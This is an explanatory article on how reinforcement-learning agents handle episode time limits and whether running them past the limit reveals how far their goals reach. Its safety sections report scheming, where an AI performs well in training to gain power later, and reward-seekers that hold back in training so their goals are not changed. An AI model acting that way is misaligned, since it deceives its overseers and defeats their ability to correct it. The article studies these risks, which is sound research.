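# Running reinforcement-learning agents past their training time limit to learn the scope of their goals

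## Episodes, time limits and goals that may outlast them

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some of what happens. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the rewarded behavior more frequent. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games and control robots, and AI companies now use the method on language models. Training usually happens in short runs. After a fixed number of steps, the trainer stops the run, resets the environment and starts over.

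An agent trained only in episodes with a fixed time limit has no experience of anything past the last step. It may have learned a goal that ends at that step, or one with no time limit. Running the agent past the limit is one way to find out more, though how much this reveals about the goal is less clear than it seems.

### An agent that collects coins

In a simple example, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid with a coin on one square. The state is the situation at a given step, which here means the positions of the agent and the coin. An action is one move up, down, left or right. The reward is 1 on a step when the agent reaches the coin and 0 on every other step. When the agent takes a coin, a new one appears on another square, so the task has no natural end. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers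 inside it.

An episode is one run of the agent, from one reset to the next. If the trainer resets the grid every 200 steps, the training time limit, T, is 200 steps. The average distance from one coin to the next is a little under seven steps, so a skilled agent collects about 30 coins per episode.

Research set-ups are bigger but work the same way. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), a policy learns to reach goals in Craftax, a survival game built for research. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal (a termination) or after 4,096 steps (a timeout), and the reset wipes its location, health and inventory. Only the changes to the policy persist, so an agent like this can't remember that earlier episodes stopped at step 4,096, and any trace the limit left would be in the policy.

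The return is the total reward from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The standard reinforcement-learning objective, as *Poly-EPO* (2026) states it before turning to language models, is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The formula sums rewards over infinitely many steps, so it contains no time limit. Discounting makes an agent favor earlier rewards, but it doesn't add a time limit, because it measures delay from the present step and not from the start of the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a coin ten steps away is worth 0.90 of a coin now, and a coin a hundred steps away is worth 0.37. A coin ten steps away is worth 0.90 whether the agent is at step 5 or step 195.

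Many algorithms also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return still to come from a given state. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 13 from its current square. It moves, receives no reward, and predicts 14 from the new square. If the later prediction is right, the earlier one should have been 0 + 0.99 × 14 = 13.86, so the algorithm moves it part of the way towards 13.86. Updating one value estimate from a later one is called bootstrapping. This is less straightforward at step 200, where the run stops but the supply of coins doesn't. How the algorithm handles the prediction there affects what the agent learns.

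The algorithm keeps changing the policy during training, but in a test the experimenter freezes the policy and observes the agent. The experimenter can also change the conditions, for example by using a larger grid or removing the reset at step 200.

### Why anyone asks how far a goal reaches

If an agent is skilled at collecting coins in 200-step episodes, the goals "get coins before step 200" and "get coins" would explain its behaviour equally well. The two goals could lead to different behaviour only in the last few steps of an episode, when the next coin is too far away to reach in time. Even then, an agent with the time-limited goal loses nothing by walking towards the coin. A good training score therefore doesn't show the scope of the agent's goal, which is the stretch of time whose outcomes the agent acts as if it cares about.

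Whether a goal outlasts the episode matters little for a coin-collecting agent, but it matters for AI safety. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and he estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce it in goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer needs situational awareness, which means it understands that it is a model in training and roughly how the training works. It also needs a goal that extends past the current episode, because an AI that cares about nothing later would have no reason to perform well now in order to gain power later.

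Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span of time after an action that training actively pressures the model to take into account. A later time can fall inside this span only if events at that time can affect the updates to the policy. For a training process that ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing after 1 July could have changed an update, but it could be much shorter. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes later than those that can affect the updates. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that trains to get as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes and ends up with the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time.

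Under Carlsmith's definition, only consequences that have actually happened extend the incentivized episode. A trainer could base today's update on a forecast of what an action will lead to next year, but Carlsmith chose not to count forecasts. A bootstrapped value estimate at step 200 is such a forecast, so an algorithm can train the coin collector as if coins after step 200 counted, even though the incentivized episode still ends at step 200 under this definition.

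He also warns against assuming that the incentivized episode matches what the trainer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) support this warning. Simple agents played a prisoner's dilemma against their past selves, in which cooperating lost an agent half a point now and gained it a full point on the next step. With the discount factor at 0, so that only present reward should matter, a plain learning algorithm almost always produced defectors. But agents often cooperated once the researchers added an outer loop that replaced less successful agents with copies of more successful ones. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, another standard algorithm, settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

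### Does training push against beyond-episode goals?

The case for expecting goals to stay within the episode is that outcomes after the incentivized episode don't affect the updates, so they can't directly reinforce any concern for what happens then. Where such a concern reduces reward within the episode, the updates will work against it. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it some time in the next century. The letter may be more likely to get the problem solved eventually, but it earns no reward, so training makes such letters less likely.

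That penalty applies only when reward now conflicts with outcomes later, and in many environments the two never conflict. Nothing the coin collector does before step 200 changes anything after the reset. It collects the same 30 coins whether its goal is "get coins" or "get coins before step 200", so the updates don't favor either goal.

Carlsmith also argues that goals may outlast the episode because they don't have time limits by default. A model trained on maths problems could naturally learn the goal "solve the maths problem I've been given", and a five-minute limit doesn't imply that the answer stops mattering afterwards. Making the model indifferent to everything after some point would take extra work. He is also unsure what unit of time a model would track, if any. Simulation steps and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) don't correspond consistently to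 calendar time, so a limit in one unit may not hold in another. He thinks this makes goals that extend past the episode somewhat more likely.

Carlsmith points out that the basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes, since neither kind of training can respond to the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. He still suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because a model that has practised thinking a month ahead has more of the habits and knowledge useful for pursuing a longer-range goal. He calls part of this intuition very hazy.

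Another gap in the argument is that trainers can directly reward signs of long-term concern. A company that wants a model to pursue profit over several years can't wait that long for each update, so it might reward actions that seem likely to increase profit later. If the company judges those actions well enough, a model that really aims at long-term profit may score highest, even though the later profit itself never affects an update.

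The argument against beyond-episode goals therefore seems weaker than it first appears. It shows that later outcomes don't reward concern for the long term, but not that training removes such concern. When episodes can't affect one another, training may push little in either direction. The result then depends on which goal the learning algorithm happens to find first or build most easily, and nobody can determine that from the reward function.

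In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith proposed training models on episodes of different lengths and then testing how far ahead their concern extends. He wanted models without situational awareness, since a model that understands it is in training might behave strategically. Experimenters would first have to establish how long the incentivized episode is for their training method, and he cited the prisoner's dilemma results of Krueger and colleagues as an early example of such a check. He thought they could then adapt existing experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal once conditions change. He added that some versions would need fairly capable models, with enough sense of time to weigh coins now against coins later.

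### Where the question stands in 2026

Whether language models will have goals that outlast their training episodes is still an open question. On 12 March 2026, Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, published a post about reward-seekers, hypothetical models that pursue reward as an end in itself. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that reinforces its current actions. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants reward for a larger "self", such as every copy of the model that runs on the same weights. For models in the near future, the post gave tentative credences of 55% to the on-episode kind and 45% to the beyond-episode kind. The 45% includes 25% for models that guard their goals, meaning that they hold back in training so that training won't change them, and 20% for models that don't. These credences only compare types of reward-seeker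 and don't measure how likely a model is to be one.

Much of the uncertainty is about whether episodes affect each other. In another post, from 28 March, Redwood Research argued that a reward-seeker that tried to cooperate across episodes would give up some reward on the current one, so training would remove the tendency. This argument applies wherever the model gets the chance to make such a trade. According to the 12 March post, though, current training setups seem to offer few such chances, in which case a beyond-episode reward-seeker could get through training without hiding anything. The scope of a model's goals could also be narrower than an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that would optimize for the reinforcement of a single action.

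Observation hasn't resolved this so far. People who looked at the reasoning OpenAI's o3 produced late in its training often thought the model was just an on-episode reward-seeker and so less of a worry. The response in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* was "we can't tell what it is". Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which changes a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards so that pursuing the grader's judgment and pursuing the intended objective lead to different behavior. But OpenAI notes in its account of the work that the method's definition of reward-seeking doesn't separate a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective.

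Some language models already reason about what comes after the episode. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that this model occasionally considers, unprompted, that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. In their examples, the model appears to regard the goals it is protecting as the ones its developers intended. Even so, Carlsmith's experiment would be less reliable on a model that reasons like this, because its behaviour in a test may be part of a plan.

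A small agent on a grid has no such plans. It doesn't know that training exists and can't deliberately mislead anyone, which allows a very simple test. The experimenter trains the agent with time limit T, freezes the policy, starts a run as usual, and skips the reset at step T. The experimenter then watches whether the agent keeps collecting coins during the overrun, the part of the run after step T, or does something else.

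## How time limits are used in training and what they leave undecided

Trainers set time limits for two reasons. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a robot has to get as far as it can in ten seconds. In other cases a task such as collecting coins could go on forever, and the trainer cuts it off only so that the agent starts again somewhere else and meets a wider range of situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) worked out how a learning algorithm should treat the limit in each case. They thought most of the field, including the designers of its popular benchmarks, had overlooked the question.

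A termination means the task is over and the agent can collect no more reward, so the correct value for whatever follows is 0. If the episode ends in a timeout, only the step limit has run out, and there would have been more reward to collect unless the limit is part of the task.

### Three treatments of the last step

On an ordinary step, the algorithm moves a value estimate towards the target r + γv(s′), where r is the reward and v(s′) is the estimate for the next state. This calculation gave 13.86 for the coin collector. Pardo and colleagues compare three treatments of a time limit, which differ in the target at a timeout and in whether the estimate takes the remaining time as an input.

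| Treatment | Ordinary step | Termination | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent: timeout treated as termination, no time input | r + γv(s′) | r | r |
| Time-aware agent: remaining time given as input | r + γv(s′, T − t − 1) | r | r |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | r + γv(s′) | r | r + γv(s′) |

Here t counts steps from 0, so T − t − 1 is the number of steps left after the current one.

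Suppose the coin collector makes its 200th move, gets no coin, and lands on a square from which it predicts a return of 14. Under the standard treatment, the target is 0. The same move at step 120 would have had a target of 13.86. The agent has no step count, so the algorithm trains the same estimate toward both targets, and the estimate settles at an average weighted by how often each target occurs.

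This problem is called state aliasing, which means that two situations look identical to the agent but differ in a way that matters. Pardo and colleagues picture a time-limited environment as a stack of T copies of the same world, where every step moves the agent to the next copy. Without the remaining time, the agent can't tell which copy it is in. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, prove a lower bound on the resulting error. If one estimate is used for two different remaining times, it must be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the difference between the true values. Their countdown runs to a robot's next choice of subgoal, not to the end of an episode, but the proof works for any countdown. If coins really stopped counting after step 200, a square would be worth about 12 at the start of an episode and 0 on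 the last move with the coin out of reach. A single estimate would then be off by at least about 6 at one of those times.

The standard treatment doesn't necessarily teach the agent a deadline, though. In the coin grid, any arrangement of agent and coin is about equally likely at every step, so about one in 200 visits to a given arrangement falls on the last step of an episode. The average target is then r + 0.995 × 0.99 × v(s′), which is what the algorithm would use with no time limit and a discount factor of 0.985. The estimated value just after the agent takes a coin falls from about 15 to about 10. The agent has learned to discount future coins slightly more at every step, but its best move is still towards the coin, at step 199 as much as at step 5.

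The size of the distortion also depends on what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues point out that if an agent stays in its starting state for a whole T-step episode, one in T of its visits to that state ends the episode, but if it always leaves immediately, the episode never ends there.

Time-aware agents avoid the conflict because they have separate estimates for the same square with one step left and with 80 steps left. This approach suits a task whose limit is real. If the limit never changes, a count of the steps so far works as well as a count of the steps left, and the agent could in principle keep that count itself. Partial-episode bootstrapping suits a task with no natural end. It treats the timeout as an interruption, so the target for the coin collector's 200th move is 13.86 again, as though the run had continued.

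### Jumping on the last step

A task that Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem has only two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. The only action in B gives a reward of -1 and keeps the agent there.

If T is 10, an agent that jumps on step k earns 1 point and then loses 1 point on each of the 10 − k remaining steps, for a total of k − 9. Jumping on the first step gives −8, on the ninth 0, and on the tenth +1. A time-aware agent can learn to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth. An agent without a clock can't tell the tenth step from the first, so its best policy is never to jump, which gives a total of 0.

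Suppose an experimenter skips the reset and lets the time-aware agent run for ten more steps. It is stuck in the trap, so it loses 10 points and finishes on −9. The agent acted optimally for the task it trained on, and the decision that led to the loss came on the last step of the normal episode. Anyone who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the agent broke down after step 10. The overrun adds no evidence about the agent's goal, because the agent has no choices in B.

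An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping would do better over the same 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the endless penalties after a jump have a present value of −99, which brings the jump's total value to −98. The agent therefore stays in A and scores 0. An experimenter who compared the two agents only on the overrun would see the one that is worse at the original ten-step task as more competent.

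A time-limited objective can also change behavior well before the limit. In another of the paper's tasks, Queue of Cars, the agent drives behind a slow line of traffic, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit. With unlimited time and no discounting, the agent should never overtake, because staying in the queue always gets it there eventually, while overtaking at every slot succeeds only about 35% of the time. With a limit of 15 steps, an agent that always stays in the queue reaches the exit in only about 30% of episodes. The time-aware agent learned to take the risk when it was running late. Five agents that weren't given the remaining time as input could only choose a mix of safe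 and dangerous moves for each position.

### How value leaks out of reach

The Two-Goal Gridworld shows how the averaging in the standard treatment can affect behavior. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left. It loses 1 point for each move and none for staying put. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained agents using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and a table holding one value for each action in each cell.

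From a cell next to a goal, one move collects the reward and ends the episode, so these cells are worth 50 − 1 = 49 and 20 − 1 = 19. For every other cell, the paper gives this formula for the standard agent:

v(s) = ⅔ × (−1 + γ × value of the best neighboring cell) + ⅓ × (−1)

Two times out of three there is another step to come, and the algorithm bootstraps from the neighboring cell. One time out of three the move was the last of the episode, and the target is just the cost of moving. A cell two steps from the 50-point goal is therefore worth

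⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) − ⅓ = 31.34.

The same calculation gives 11.54 on the side of the 20-point goal. Applying the formula again gives the values for cells further out. The table compares these values with those for the other two treatments, for cells where the 20-point goal is too far away to matter.

| Steps to the 50-point goal | Standard agent | Time-aware agent, three steps left | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
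|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 43.1 |

An episode that starts four steps from the goal cannot reach it, because the episode would end one step short. The best choice there is to stay put, for a total of 0, but the standard agent estimates 12, so it sets off towards the goal and loses 3 points. An episode that starts four steps away can move into the cell three steps away, which already has a high estimate because other episodes started closer and reached the goal. Bootstrapping passes that value back from cell to cell and from episode to episode, until it reaches cells from which no episode can reach the goal. Pardo and colleagues call this leakage.

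Methods that learn only from each episode's complete return, without bootstrapping, don't have this leak, but they still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

If an experimenter skipped the reset in the gridworld, the standard agent would reach the goal on the fourth step and collect 50 points. It would look like an agent whose goal extends beyond the episode, even though its trainer had treated every timeout as if no reward could follow it. The time-aware agent would be harder to test because it has a separate table of values for each of the three time steps and none for a fourth. The experimenter would have to choose which table to use, and that choice would determine the result.

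An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the 50-point goal. Even from ten steps away, it values that goal at about 36, compared with 19 for stepping into the small goal when it is adjacent. This is the right policy for unlimited time, and the agent learned it entirely from three-step episodes.

### A dive and two hours of hopping

Pardo and colleagues also tested the treatments on larger tasks, using neural networks instead of tables. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that learns a policy and value estimates together. On various simulated robots, PPO generally learned better and more stably with the remaining time as an input. The standard agents, which lacked this input, often kept up at first but then stopped improving, because better agents reach the timeout more often and each timeout adds to the conflict between targets. With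 a discount factor of 1, which counts rewards near the limit in full, the standard agents often got drastically worse.

In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying up. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to hop along and then throw itself forward at the end, which gained it some extra distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a photo finish and note that the dive would generally lead to a fall, and so to termination, if the simulation went on. As in the Last Moment problem, the agent gives up its ability to continue when continuing would earn no more reward.

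The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping received no clock and learned to keep going. After training on short episodes, it hopped for a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time, until the test ended. The training limit is 200 steps in the paper's introduction but 300 in its account of the experiment. An earlier workshop version explains the mismatch, since it has results for limits of 200, 300 and 400.

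The same version shows that long runs were uncommon. Pardo and colleagues trained agents from 40 random seeds with the 200-step limit. The bootstrapping agent reached a million steps seven times, so at least 33 of the seeds never produced a run that long. Treating timeouts as terminations made long runs much harder to learn, but in its longest run, on a single seed, the standard agent still hopped for 7,238 steps, 36 times the training limit.

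Infinite Cube Pusher is closer to the coin collector. A motorized ball earns 1 point for pushing a cube to a target, which then jumps to a new random position, so the task never ends. The agents trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and were tested for 1,000 steps. At best, the bootstrapping agent reached 36 targets in one test run and the standard agent reached 21, though the standard agent's performance fell considerably later in training. An agent could not reach nearly 21 targets in the first 50 steps, so the standard agent also kept working long after its training limit. Its lower score looks like a difference in skill and is no reason to think it had learned a deadline.

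The Hopper comparison shows that the same robot, with the same reward for moving forward, can behave in opposite ways at the time limit, depending on how the trainer handles that limit. It doesn't isolate the effect of the update target, because the agent that dived had both a clock and a time-limited objective, while the agent that kept hopping had neither.

### How software marks the two endings

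For years the most common software made the distinction easy to miss. Gym, OpenAI's standard library of environments, returned a single "done" signal whenever an episode ended and stored the reason in a separate field that many users didn't know about. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known value-learning algorithm) handled timeouts correctly.

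Gym version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and its successor Gymnasium has kept them. Truncation is Gymnasium's word for a cut-off from outside the task. It includes timeouts as well as cases such as a robot leaving its permitted area. The developers had considered less disruptive changes, but old code would then have kept running with the mistake in it. The correct target, as given in the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, is

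target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × v(s′),

where "terminated" is 1 after a termination and 0 otherwise. After a timeout the last term stays in, which is partial-episode bootstrapping. If the limit is part of the task, Gymnasium's documentation counts reaching it as a termination and requires some representation of the remaining time in the agent's input.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the practical difference between termination and truncation with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, it doesn't matter whether the car would crash just beyond it. If it is a truncation, training encourages the agent to drive as though the race will continue, which is safer but slower over the race's actual laps.

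Separating the termination and truncation signals isn't quite enough, because many libraries reset the environment automatically when an episode ends. The next observation then belongs to a new episode, and an algorithm that bootstraps from it will use the value of the wrong state. *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a library that saves the old episode's final observation for bootstrapping. *rl-triton* (2026) also distinguishes the two signals in low-level GPU code, using a value of 0 after a termination and a supplied estimate after a truncation.

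*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrapping at time limits standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Treating timeouts as true endings is especially harmful for these algorithms. As an agent improves, timeouts happen in different places, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading. On one gridworld, Pardo and colleagues found that a larger store of old experience badly slowed learning, and that bootstrapping at timeouts almost eliminated the slowdown.

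The problem still turns up in new work. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) list the mishandling of timeouts as one of three reasons why the soft actor-critic algorithm had done worse than PPO at training legged robots in large simulations. After they fixed all three problems, it matched PPO on every robot they tried, but this result doesn't show how much the timeouts contributed.

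Language-model agents have other boundaries of this kind. A long research task may not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the training software may then store one episode as several samples. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) applies the same rule here, so that bootstrapping stops only at a true termination and never at a boundary created by the infrastructure.

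Another remedy is to let training runs continue past the nominal limit until discounting makes any remaining reward negligible, as in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). For the coin collector, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of a tenth of a coin, that would take 688 extra steps. The value estimates would then reflect coins the agent actually collected after step 200. If those estimates shaped the policy, the incentivized episode in Carlsmith's sense would be longer too.

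### What the objective doesn't rank

Under a time-limited objective, the return for a whole episode has exactly T terms:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r₍T−1₎

The return counts only rewards up to the time limit, step T. If T is 200, two policies that act identically for 200 steps have the same return, even if one then keeps collecting coins and the other walks into a wall. An agent's behavior past the limit therefore depends on how its policy generalizes, meaning how the network responds to inputs that were absent from training or appeared only in other circumstances.

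The coin collector without a clock needs to generalize very little to continue past the time limit. At step 201 it observes an agent and a coin on a grid, as it did at every earlier step, and a frozen policy that depends only on their positions will respond in the same way. It would keep collecting coins even if its trainer had meant the task to end at step 200. In a case like this, continuing is weak evidence about goal scope, because the agent has no information about the time that could lead it to act differently. Other agents may have such information. Pardo and colleagues mention that observations can contain clues to the time, such as the distance travelled, and that networks with memory can partly make up for a missing clock.

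A time-aware agent does get new inputs in an overrun. Gymnasium has a component that adds the step count to the agent's observation. In the pole-balancing example in the Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers*, the count has a declared range of 0 to 500, so step 501 falls outside it. Pardo and colleagues scaled the remaining time to run from 1 down to −1. If an experimenter let that number keep falling for 300 steps after a 300-step episode, it would reach −3, a value the network never received in training. The agent might keep trying to dive or go back to hopping, and its objective would have favored neither. Holding the input at −1 would be a different experiment, because it would signal on every step that time had just run out. Resetting it to 1 would be a third, because it would signal that a new episode had begun.

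Partial-episode bootstrapping ranks behavior after T, but only through predictions. The agent never experiences step 201 in training, so its estimate for the state at step 200 has to come from runs that passed through similar states earlier. This works well when situations recur, as they do on the coin grid or in a steady hopping gait, but the value estimates may be wrong when a long run leads somewhere new. Pardo and colleagues say the method needs reliable estimates, and they recommend starting episodes from widely varied states so that the agent sees more of the places a longer run could reach.

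## What an implicit deadline is and what it predicts

A run past step T is evidence about a deadline only if an agent with one would behave differently from an agent without one. To work out the predictions, it helps to describe the scope of a goal as a weight, w(t), which measures how much an outcome at step t counts in the agent's choices. An agent at step k then acts as if it were maximizing

w(k)rₖ + w(k+1)rₖ₊₁ + w(k+2)rₖ₊₂ + …

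Here r is whatever the agent cares about, such as coins, and may differ from the training reward. The weight summarizes the choices an agent would make and needn't exist anywhere inside the network. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Time Consistent Discounting*).

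### Five hypotheses about goal scope

Under a timeless goal, w(t) is 1 at every step, so a coin at step 10,000 counts as much as a coin at step 10. Coins never run out on the grid, so if this goal is taken literally, an agent that rests for a million steps does as well as one that starts at once, because both collect infinitely many coins. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* summarizes this as "Immortal agents are lazy". Lattimore and Hutter avoid infinite totals by assuming that undiscounted rewards eventually dwindle. For the coin grid, it is simpler to suppose that a timeless agent slightly prefers earlier coins.

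An agent has an implicit deadline if w(t) is 1 up to some step D and 0 afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter call this a fixed lifetime. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent with a finite horizon m "does not care what happens after time step m". Training fits deadlines later than T as well as it fits the natural guess, D = T. An agent with a deadline at step 1,000 collects the same 30 coins in a 200-step episode, and a 400-step test would end long before its deadline.

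With a moving lookahead, the weight depends on how far an outcome is from the present. Ordinary discounting works this way, giving an outcome at step t a weight of γ to the power t − k when the agent is at step k. Lattimore and Hutter mention that this can be justified by imagining that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. If γ is 0.99, the agent can expect to live about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 more steps, whatever step it is on. The weight falls off gradually, so the next 100 steps carry about 63% of the total and the next 459 carry 99%.

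A lookahead can also end abruptly, so that the agent counts the next H steps fully and ignores everything later. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a prize of 1/2 now, 2/3 after waiting one step, 3/4 after waiting two, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to wait once and then take the prize, but at the next step it makes the same plan again, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 takes the prize after eight or nine steps.

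The weight might instead be tied to the current episode, however long that lasts. The prediction for an overrun then depends on what the agent treats as the episode's end. If it's the reset, skipping the reset just makes the episode longer, but if it's step 200, the agent has a deadline. Carlsmith's warning about what trainers call an episode applies here too, because the agent may not have learned the same boundary the trainers use.

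Finally, the agent may have no goal, only habits that particular states trigger. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out how to compare this kind of explanation with a goal-based one, using behavior alone. They moved a triangle around a grid with four colored balloons and calculated how probable its path was under each description. An "agent" heads for one balloon, with occasional errors. A "device" chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description fitted hundreds of millions of times better. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description fitted about 940 times better.

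The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, only reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights. A coin collector's frozen policy is also mechanically a set of responses. The habit hypothesis is the stronger claim that those responses stop producing coin collecting once circumstances change.

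### Predictions before and after the limit

Continued pursuit means the agent keeps collecting coins at about its usual rate. Stopping means it no longer collects them, although it still could. Looping means it repeats a sequence of states without progress. Degradation is a gradual fall in performance, and collapse is a sudden breakdown, as when a robot falls over.

Whatever its goal, an agent can also fail to collect coins because of a competence failure, a loss of the ability to act effectively in unfamiliar conditions. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. A deadline changes the agent's disposition but not its ability.

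| Hypothesis | Before T | Continued pursuit after T | Stopping after T | Looping after T | Degradation or collapse after T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless goal | Steady pursuit | Expected | Not expected | Competence failure | Competence failure |
| Implicit deadline at T | Steady pursuit, perhaps a change near T | Possible through habit | Possible | Possible | Possible, since nothing is at stake |
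| Moving lookahead | Pursuit of whatever is in range | Expected | Possible if nothing is in range | Competence failure, or endless postponement | Competence failure |
| Goal tied to the episode | Like a deadline if the agent expects the end at T | Expected if only a reset ends the episode | Possible if T counts as the end | As for a deadline if T counts as the end | As for a deadline if T counts as the end |
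| Habits alone | Pursuit in familiar states | Expected while states stay familiar | Possible where no useful response exists | Possible where responses lead back to earlier states | Possible in unfamiliar states |

Before T, a deadline is visible in an agent's behavior only where a choice affects what happens after T. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) describes the general pattern in an appendix. The best policy for a process with a fixed number of steps depends on the time only in a phase near the end. On the coin grid, that phase is the last few steps.

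An experimenter could detect the difference earlier. Suppose the grid offers a single coin five steps away and a pile of five coins 15 steps away, and taking either makes the other vanish. An agent that chose the single coin would collect only two or three coins at its normal rate in the time it takes to reach the pile, so at step 5 an agent should choose the pile whether its goal is timeless or ends at step 200. At step 190 the timeless agent should still choose the pile, but the agent with the deadline should take the single coin because it can't reach the pile by step 200. An agent that counts only the next ten steps should take the single coin both times. The test works only if the agent can distinguish step 190 from step 5.

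Ordinary good performance reveals much less. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 environments from popular benchmarks. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could play perfectly by always taking the action that would earn the most reward if all its later moves were random. Doing well in these environments therefore doesn't show that an agent plans far ahead. More of the same data doesn't settle the matter either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is about inferring goals from behavior, notes that several reward functions typically fit even an infinite amount of data.

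### A policy that can't tell the time

For some agents, an overrun can't provide any evidence about a deadline. The argument has three premises:

1. A frozen policy with no memory chooses its action, or the probabilities of its actions, from the current observation alone.
2. The observation contains nothing that depends on how many steps have passed.
3. To act on a deadline, an agent must respond differently to the same situation before and after it.

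An agent whose policy has no access to the time, such as the coin collector without a clock, can't act on a deadline, whatever happened in training. If it stops in an overrun, something about the state it has reached must have made it stop.

This also holds for a policy that acts randomly. A policy that gives up with a probability of 1 in 200 at every step lasts 200 steps on average, but if it is still going at step 200, it is no more likely to give up then than it was at step 5.

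The learned value estimates show the same limitation. Pardo and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. The time-aware agent learned that the expected return shrinks as the end approaches, while the agent without a time input learned a roughly constant estimate. Ignoring the time can hurt performance, as the Last Moment problem showed and *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also points out. Trainers who want behavior to change over time therefore have a reason to include the time in the agent's input. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), an agent designed for more general forms of discounting receives the time step as an input, unlike the two baseline agents.

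If an agent has no way to express a deadline, a timeless goal may be a fair description of its behavior, but a moving lookahead would fit too. The absence of a deadline follows from how the trainer built the agent, so the experimenter knew about it before the test.

The argument fails for agents with memory, such as recurrent networks, and for agents whose observations contain clues about the time. Suppose a walking robot always starts at the same place and reaches the 50-meter mark around step 200. A memoryless policy that stops at 50 meters would look as if it had a deadline around step 200, which is one reason to vary the clock and the state separately.

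### Why an expired goal doesn't predict stopping

If an agent can tell the time and does have a deadline, it may seem obvious that it should stop. But that doesn't follow from the definition:

1. After the deadline, every outcome has a weight of 0.
2. Every course of action therefore has the same total value, 0.
3. A goal favors one action over another only if their values differ.

After the deadline, standing still and collecting coins are both worth 0. The goal no longer favors any action, so something else determines what the agent does.

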